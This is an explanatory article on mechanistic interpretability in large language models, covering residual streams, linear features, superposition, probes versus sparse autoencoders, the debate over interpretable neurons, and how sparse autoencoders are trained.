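# Finding, examining and editing features inside large language models, and who is able to do it

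## What a language model computes and what a feature is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next word or word fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by picking one, adding it to the text and running the model again. Engineers design the training procedure, but they don't individually choose the billions of numbers it sets inside the model. Interpretability is the effort to find out what those numbers do.

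Researchers can learn a good deal about a model just by asking it questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this behavioural study and contrasts it with mechanistic interpretability, which examines the computation that produces the answers. Behavioural tests are quick and take few resources. They can confirm that a model has an ability, but failing to find one proves little, since a different question might have brought it out. Mechanistic interpretability could in principle do better, but it takes far more resources and its explanations are often incomplete.

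In much of this work, researchers look for something inside the model that corresponds to a bridge, a lie or a bug in code, then change it and see what happens. Whether such a thing exists, and what form it takes, depends on how the model computes.

### One sentence, start to finish

When a language model is given the input "He is the", one candidate for the next word is "king". The model first splits the input into three tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. In Gaperon, a model with the same basic design as Meta's Llama, each vector has 4,096 numbers, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

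These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Gaperon. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts, an attention part and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP). Each part computes a new vector for every token and adds it to the one already there. If h is a token's vector on entering a layer, then:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

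h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running total is the residual stream, a picture of the transformer that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. By the end of Gaperon's stack, the vector at "the" equals its starting vector plus 64 additions. That is very convenient for anyone studying the model, because a sum comes apart into its terms. (The equations leave out a step that rescales the vectors. For any one input it acts roughly like multiplication by a constant, so the sum survives as an approximation.)

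Attention moves information from one token to another. Several heads work in parallel, and each computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. To update "the", a head multiplies the query at "the" entry by entry with each of the keys at "He", "is" and "the", and adds up the products for each key to get a score. It converts the three scores into proportions that sum to one and mixes the values in those proportions. It then multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the stream at "the". This could carry the fact that the subject is male to the end of the sentence.

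The feed-forward part handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the model's neurons. The original transformer used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Newer models such as Llama 3 use more elaborate versions.

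Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the vector at the last token, "the", can draw on the whole input. The model compares this final vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, gets a score for each and converts the scores into probabilities. "King" gets a high score if its stored vector points in much the same direction as the final vector.

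### Weights and activations, reading and changing

Training fixes the model's weights, which are the numbers in the lookup table and all the matrices. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, including the residual stream, the attention shares and the neuron values. Changing "He" to "She" in the input changes activations throughout the model but none of the weights.

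A researcher can read a model's activations and weights without affecting its computation. A common tool for reading activations is the probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to tell whether, say, a sentence is in the past tense. A researcher can also change the computation by overwriting activations while the model runs, or by altering the weights, which affects every later run.

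*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates the claim that a model forms a representation from the claim that it uses one, and a probe tests only the first. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical result that shows how little a successful probe can mean. If a suitable one-layer network with random weights is given a list of true-or-false inputs, a simple readout can recover whether both inputs in any pair are true. Nobody trained the network to compute this, and nothing in it depends on the answer. To show that a model uses some information, one has to change that information and check whether the output changes.

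### Neurons, directions and features

The neuron is the obvious unit to start with because it is already part of the model. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so there is some reason to expect individual neurons to mean something. There is no such reason to expect this of the individual numbers in the residual stream, because one could rotate all its vectors and adjust the weights to match, and the model would behave identically even though every number in the stream would be different. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the word "neuron" only where the architecture singles out the individual axes.

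Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if changing it also affects the model's behaviour on more than one of those things. Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons with a single clear meaning were rare in large language models, but researchers still disagree about how much neurons mix unrelated meanings.

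The usual alternative is a direction, which is a pattern across many activations, written as a vector. To measure how strongly a direction is present, one multiplies it with the activation vector entry by entry and adds up the products (the dot product). A single neuron is the special case of a direction with a one in one entry and zeros everywhere else.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's plans, that the model represents internally, such as the fact that a text is in French. Some features may have no name in any human language. Researchers use the word inconsistently. Elhage and colleagues offered three working definitions without committing to any of them, while Barez and colleagues apply the term to structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and affects the related behaviour. It is safer to distinguish the property from the direction in the activations,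 because experiments have to establish whether a given direction represents a given property.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent features as directions. If it holds, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum:

h ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each w is the direction for one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature on the current input. Adding more of w₁ should make the model behave as if the first feature were more strongly present.

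The idea predates transformers. In older systems that assigned one vector to each word, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". How often such arithmetic worked depended on the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, got 75% on one collection of these analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

Results from language models are similarly mixed. Researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the Golden Gate Bridge. But Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and others found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. In two other models, relations that appear often in the training text, such as that between a country and its capital, had a linear form, while rarer ones, such as that between a company and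 its chief executive, did not.

A probe sometimes fails because it tests for the wrong feature, even though the model represents the same information in another form. One group trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello and probed it for the colour of the piece on each square. The probes were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers instead probed for whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

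So the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers specify the model, the place inside it, the feature and the test data for each claim. This would replace the general hypothesis with many narrower ones that experiments can settle. Most methods in use still assume that features are directions, and this assumption often works.

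### Superposition

If features are directions, a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 that are all perpendicular to one another, and a model trained on much of the internet plausibly has use for more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. As a result, when one feature is present, the readings for the others shift a little. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

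Elhage and colleagues showed that this happens in networks small enough to understand completely. They generated lists of feature values and trained a network to compress each list into fewer numbers and then recover it, with a ReLU as the last step. When the features were rarely zero, a network with two dimensions for five features kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the five features were equally important and each was nonzero 5% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never reduced the network's error.

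Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. The best arrangement for three equally important, equally sparse features is an equilateral triangle, with directions of length one set 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. Storing the features means multiplying each direction by its feature's strength and adding the results. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applying the ReLU.

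| Feature strengths | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the output is exact. When two are on at equal strength, each reduces the other's output by half. If one is less than half as strong as the other, its output is zero. When all three are on at equal strength, their directions cancel and the stored vector is zero, just as it is when no features are on. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could tell those two cases apart.

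When two features are on, the vector still contains the information about both, so a better decoder that assumes at most two features are ever on could recover them exactly. How much a model can store therefore depends on how the features are read, so *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats storing features as directions and reading them back linearly as separate assumptions. Shi and colleagues report that the number of dimensions a single linear readout needs grows nearly with the square of the number of features on at once, whereas for a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation it grows roughly linearly.

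How often this matters depends on sparsity. If each of the three features is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, then about 1% of the inputs that turn on any of them turn on two or more. If each is on half the time, more than half of those inputs do. Extra dimensions help too. A standard formula gives a lower bound on the largest overlap between any two directions. For three directions in two dimensions the bound is 0.5, which the triangle reaches, but for a million directions in 4,096 dimensions it is only about 0.016.

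Overlap also makes it harder to change one feature without changing another. Suppose that only the second feature is on, at strength 1, and a researcher adds one unit of w₁ to switch on the first. The reading for the second feature then drops from 1 to 0.5.

It is not yet known whether large language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks. Polysemantic neurons fit the hypothesis but do not prove it, because they can also arise in other ways. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons will respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Researchers can check their answers in a toy network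 because they chose its features, but in a real model the features are unknown and their directions have to be estimated, often with a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

### Access, and the order of the work

Finding, examining and editing features requires white-box access, which means being able to see a model's weights and activations. Black-box access means seeing only the model's inputs and outputs. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data. A closed model's weights stay with the developer, so everyone else uses it through an app or a programming interface.

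*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into breaking it into parts, describing what each part does and validating the descriptions. In practice there are a few more steps. A researcher chooses what kind of unit to look at, extracts candidates from the model, labels each one and tests whether the label is right. Changing the unit makes little sense until that test is done. After the change, the researcher checks whether the model's behaviour changed as the label predicts and whether anything else changed too. If a check fails, either the label or the unit was wrong, and the researcher has to find out which.

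## Choosing which internal unit to examine

Before extracting anything, a researcher usually chooses among single neurons, directions fitted to labelled examples, and large sets of directions that a second network learns without labels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds larger objects, such as circuits (several components that carry out a computation together) and the overall shape of activity across many units. Researchers can combine these options, and circuits in particular have to be built from smaller units.

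| Unit | Cost | What it can find | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | No training, only running text through the model | Whatever the model has given a neuron of its own | One neuron responds to several things, or one concept spreads over many neurons |
| Direction fitted to labelled examples | A set of labels and very little computing | A concept the researcher already has in mind | The direction tracks something else that differs between the examples |
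| Set of directions learned without labels | A large training run for each place in each model | Concepts nobody thought to look for | The set misses a concept, splits it up or changes with the random seed |

Training a large collection of sparse autoencoders takes far more compute than training a probe. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's 2024 collection for the Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth as much compute to train as GPT-3. Someone with a laptop and some examples can train a probe for one concept.

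### Fitting a direction to labelled examples

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for French text. They collect some French passages and some English ones, run them all through the model and record the activation vector h at the same place each time. The simplest method is to subtract one average from the other:

d = (average h for French) − (average h for English)

This is the difference of means. To classify a new passage, the researcher takes the dot product of d with the passage's activation vector and checks whether the result is above or below the midpoint between the two groups' average scores.

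A logistic probe instead looks for the direction that best separates the examples. It computes a probability from a vector v and a number b:

p(French) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·h + b))

Training adjusts v and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the examples, where y is 1 for French and 0 for English.

The two methods can give quite different directions, even with two numbers per activation and six passages:

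| English | French |
|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| (3, 4) | (5, 4) |

Here French adds 2 to the first number, while something unrelated, such as passage length, moves both numbers together. The averages are (1, 2) and (3, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 0). Dividing the passages at the midpoint, where the first number is 2, puts the English passage at (3, 4) and the French one at (1, 0) on the wrong sides, so only four of the six passages are classified correctly.

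A logistic probe with v = (2, −2) and b = 0 gets all six right. It gives every French passage a probability of 88% and every English one 12%, because subtracting the second number cancels the effect of length. (A longer v in the same direction would fit these six points even better, without limit, so researchers usually add a penalty for large values.)

The logistic probe is good for detecting French, but the difference of means shows how French changes the activations. Adding the difference, (2, 0), to each English vector gives exactly the French vector beside it in the table. The difference of means may therefore be more useful to someone who wants to change the model. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found something similar in 2023 with directions for true and false statements. The difference of means classified the statements about as well as other probes did and had more effect on the model's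 behaviour.

Both methods depend on the examples. If the French passages are all news and the English ones all fiction, the direction may well represent news rather than French. Testing on passages from another source helps to catch this. A probe can also score well on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans found regions that predicted social emotions. The paper describes similar results in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An easy precaution is to fit the same probe to a randomised copy of the model and compare the two scores.

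### Known and unknown concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labeled data, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. If so, a probe trained on the strengths of these features should do better than one trained on raw activations, especially when examples are scarce, because it would only have to pick out the right feature or two.

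This has mostly not worked. In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and others at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary probes on raw activations were almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. A single SAE feature could not even fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on those prompts, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

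That test covered only one concept, harmful intent, which might have been an unlucky choice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 datasets under conditions that ought to favour SAEs: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of those methods gave no consistent improvement. In a podcast interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, say that classifiers on raw activations sometimes beat those on SAE features at tasks such as spotting hallucinations and personal data.

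One likely reason is how much information an SAE loses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated by extrapolation that when a reconstruction from the best SAEs of the time replaces a model's residual stream at one layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that converting the loss into compute is difficult, but he agreed with the general point. A probe on raw activations avoids this loss.

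Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues (2025) responded to the negative results in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They argue that the failures come from tasks where the researcher can already name the concept, and that SAEs do well at finding out which concepts matter, such as what distinguishes headlines that people click on.

This seems right, since no probe can find a concept that nobody has labelled. But working without labels also makes SAEs harder to evaluate, because a researcher can check each concept an SAE finds but has no list of the ones it missed.

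Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, has largely moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring the results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced the change. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called really simple and really boring.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

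Neurons would be an attractive third option if people could interpret them, because they are already part of the model and nobody has to guess at labels. For several years, most researchers in the field thought this was impossible.

In 2023 Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then use each explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on other text. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or about 1.7%. In the same year Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability by hand, on a scale up to 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

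Individual examples gave the same impression. *DUNE* (2026) describes three neurons in Google's small Gemma 3 270M. One responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another responds to passages on chemistry, biology and software. The third responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its automatic description scored 0.93, so a neuron can evidently get a high score without having one obvious meaning.

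The 1.7% figure may understate how many neurons have a simple meaning, because a neuron that has one can still score low if GPT-4 explains it badly or predicts its activations poorly from a good explanation. The figure also comes from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model whose neurons may not resemble those of newer models.

### The case for neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Arora, Wu and colleagues asked how many neurons a particular task needs, rather than explaining neurons one at a time. They found the most important neurons using gradients, which estimate how much the output would change with each activation. On a standard test of making a verb agree with its subject, about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's answer. On questions that require getting from a city to its state and then to the state's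 capital, small groups of neurons handled separate steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer. They concluded that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, meaning that a circuit needs no more neurons than it would SAE features.

That removes one of the main reasons for training a second network, but it doesn't show that a person can say what each of the 100 neurons does in general.

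A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate an MLP layer using features that are mostly off. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many of these features match individual neurons in both direction and activation. The remaining features varied between training runs, depending partly on the random seed, but they included many interpretable concepts that had no neuron of their own.

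Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, made all this famous. Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, had worked on OpenAI's 2023 count and on the early studies that convinced many researchers that neurons were hopeless units to examine. He now thought those studies had misread the evidence. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who praised the essay.

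Much of the argument concerns an old image model, InceptionV1, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes the messy late layers to ordinary faults in the architecture. After changing the architecture but keeping the model's size and training data the same, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He had earlier found almost none.

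For language models, Cammarata offers an explanation he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to related ones. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it an arbitrary mixture, but on his account there is a reason for everything it responds to. Under superposition, a neuron would respond to several patterns only because they rarely interfere with each other.

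### How Cammarata counted

From preliminary audits, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, have one main function, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two connected functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In most recent models, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and it can be strongly positive or negative. The neuron writes along one fixed direction, adding it when the value is positive and subtracting it when the value is negative. Counting poles means a neuron can pass even if its two signs have entirely different functions. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and twice as many poles, so even the unexplained 2–4% is 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

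The larger issue is how weak an activation has to be before an auditor ignores it. Suppose a neuron's 100 strongest activations are all on passages about the Titanic, and its next 900 are on other voyages, steam engines and a few things that are hard to place. An auditor could correctly report one function after reading the top 100 and several after reading all 1,000. Cammarata gives the Titanic neuron as a real example and says that including weaker activations mostly adds related topics. He also found that some of its apparently unrelated functions were predictions that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it only analyzed earlier text.

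The count also depends on what the auditor considers a single job. If a neuron responds to equivalent idioms in two languages, an auditor could call that one job or two. Cammarata acknowledges these problems and warns against putting much weight on a single score. He says he kept one because early reviewers felt they lacked a reference point without it.

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tests, so the change between them is not a fifty-fold improvement. OpenAI tested whether a short explanation could predict a neuron's activations numerically. Cammarata tested whether the activations he considered important had one main job, which is a much easier test to pass. He also used better tools and a different model. Some of the difference is surely real, but nobody has published both measurements for the same neurons, which would show how much.

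### Do the weak activations matter?

Ignoring weak activations is defensible if they have little effect on the model's output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one far more important than the rest, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

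The reply came on 28 November. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the same limit of 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
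| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

In the same reply, inneratom-ai questions the choice of model. Goodfire's test left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity arose because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run that check on Goodfire's model or tested the 90% claim.

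These numbers don't contradict the circuit of 100 neurons, because choosing between "is" and "are" is one narrow decision, while keeping the loss low requires getting everything else about the next token right too. They give a rough idea of how far having readable neurons is from having a readable model. A 2.9% rise in loss isn't obviously small. As Bushnaq warned about SAEs, a method could miss half or more of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

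Researchers can also judge a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) did in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, during a fellowship at Anthropic. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" on both a question about password-cracking software (for the program John the Ripper) and one about the Gospels (for the fourth Gospel's author). Judged only by the questions that activate it, the neuron would look polysemantic. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

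Linda Linsefors (2026) doesn't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons. She does expect something like it in the residual stream, where there is much more need to save space, but thinks that having it everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, researchers can start with neurons when studying an MLP but still need directions when studying the residual stream.

### The critics of the essay

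The best-known objections are about how much readable neurons would help. MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and collected responses to the post, which *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, thought the post was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. He also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the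 Researcher* (2026).

Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news was not a full solution and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's complaint has lost some of its force since October, because Goodfire has now published experiments. Hilton's complaint is as strong as before, because someone could know the main function of 90% of neurons and still understand very little of how 286,000 of them together produce a word. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both could be roughly right.

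testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a more practical worry. People wanted interpretability largely to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody expected, so a lot depends on which prompts researchers test. A neuron that has one job on ordinary text may do something else on a strange input, and the strange inputs are often the ones that matter for safety.

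The most useful evidence for choosing a unit today may be a direct comparison by Shone and Dunlap (2026). In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they picked neurons to detect harmful text without training or labels. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe is therefore still the better detector when labels are available, but when there are none, it is worth trying neurons before training an SAE.

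### Models built to be legible

Instead of finding good units in a finished model, a developer can train a model to have them. The trouble is the price.

In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks in Python code, they then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its answers. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. In one case, closing a string with the right quotation mark, they could follow the whole computation. The model records whether the opening mark was single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as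 ordinary ones of similar ability, so they can't replace ChatGPT.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a design that lets only the strongest activations through. GPT-4o-mini scored the neurons by describing each one from the text that activated it most, then using the description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate it. Half of them did, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time on average over 100 neurons, 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which must therefore have scored about 61%. In a separate manual check, all 20 neurons had a specific meaning, such as loud sounds, planning verbs or the moral at the end of a story. Matching the models on loss means that the sparse one didn't gain its higher score by predicting text less well, but it doesn't account for any difference in the models' size or the computation they need.

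Guide Labs, a startup, has tried the idea at a more practical scale. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has 8 billion parameters and makes its predictions through a layer of concepts. People labeled about 33,000 of these concepts, and the model learned roughly 100,000 more. The company's chief executive, Julius Adebayo, said it has about 90% of the ability of existing models and used less training data. This is a far smaller sacrifice than OpenAI's, partly because the design makes only the last step before the output legible and leaves the layers underneath much as they were. Some information also bypasses the concepts through a leftover term, and the 100,000 learned concepts still need names.

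## Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

Few developers build their models to be easy to interpret, so anyone who wants a list of directions without supplying labels has to extract it from a finished model. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of many thousands. The training doesn't test whether the directions are meaningful, but researchers hope that using so few for each activation will tend to produce directions a person can understand.

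### The procedure

The researcher picks a place in the model, usually the residual stream after a particular layer, then runs a lot of text through the model and records the activation vector at every token. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The model's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, and each SAE had 73,728 features and took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

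The next step is to normalise the activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiplied all their activations by one number so that the average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) whitens the activations for some of its SAEs, removing correlations and giving every direction the same variance. Scale matters because doubling every activation quadruples the squared errors but only doubles the feature strengths, so a sparsity setting that suits one scale is wrong for another.

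Let h be a normalised activation vector. The encoder computes a strength for each feature:

aᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The decoder adds up the features' directions in those strengths, plus a constant vector c:

ĥ = c + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Training adjusts every v, b and w, and c, to make this loss as small as possible on average:

Loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(a₁|w₁| + a₂|w₂| + a₃|w₃| + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, an L1 penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features. The number λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. The penalty includes the lengths |w| because without them, training could lower it by shrinking every a and lengthening every w to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

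Each feature therefore has two vectors. The encoder vector v detects the feature, as a probe does, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Like most researchers, Jørgensen and Hansen take the decoder vector w as the feature's direction, because the encoder vector may also have to cancel other effects, as the best detector of French text had to cancel the effect of passage length.

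After training, the researcher runs new text through the model and counts how many features are active per token (often written L0). They also measure how much of the variance in the activations the reconstruction explains, and count the dead features, which never activate. Finally, they replace h with the reconstruction ĥ and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

### Why the strengths come out too low

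Suppose an SAE has three directions of length one, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and no constant. The activation (1.2, 1.6) is exactly 2.0 times the third direction. It is also 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, for a total strength of 2.8. With λ at 0.1, the losses are:

| Strengths | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.6, 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0, 0, 2.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
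| 0, 0, 1.95 | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The loss is lower with the single unit, which is the right answer if the model has a feature along (0.6, 0.8). But if the model had added 1.2 of one feature to 1.6 of another, the activation would be the same, so the loss would still be lower with the single unit, and the answer would be wrong. This can happen because the loss favors sparse descriptions, and the model's own features may not give the sparsest one.

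The third row shows a different problem. With one unit at strength a, the loss is (2 − a)² + 0.1a. Its slope, −2(2 − a) + 0.1, is zero at a = 1.95, so the loss is lowest when the strength is slightly below the true value of 2. The shortfall is λ/2, or 0.05, whatever the true strength, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. A feature at 0.2 loses a quarter of its strength, and one at 0.05 is reduced to zero.

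Newer SAEs use other activation functions in large part because of this shrinkage. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. If the encoder vectors in the example equal the decoder directions, the three dot products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the third, at its full strength of 2.0.

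TopK forces every token to use the same number of features, however simple or complicated the token is. BatchTopK relaxes this by applying the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some can use more than others. JumpReLU instead gives each feature its own threshold, below which the strength is zero and above which it stays unchanged. Its usual penalty is λ times the number of active features, which is the same at 1.95 as at 2.0, so nothing pushes the strength down. (That count changes in jumps, so training has to use an approximate gradient.)

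Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also tested for shrinkage by holding fixed which features were active on each token and searching for strengths that improved the reconstruction. The strengths rose on average in ReLU SAEs, as expected from the example, but didn't tend to rise in TopK SAEs. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap in reconstruction between the two designs, so shrinkage wasn't the ReLU version's only weakness.

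### Layer, size and sparsity

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The company had already shown that the method worked on a one-layer model, but it might well have failed on a commercial product. They chose the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it has fewer numbers than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with, and partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, hoping to find many features without getting so close to the output that all of them were about the next token.

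The three Claude SAEs had fewer than 300 features active on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance. They differed in size, and in the largest one most of the features were dead:

| Features | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
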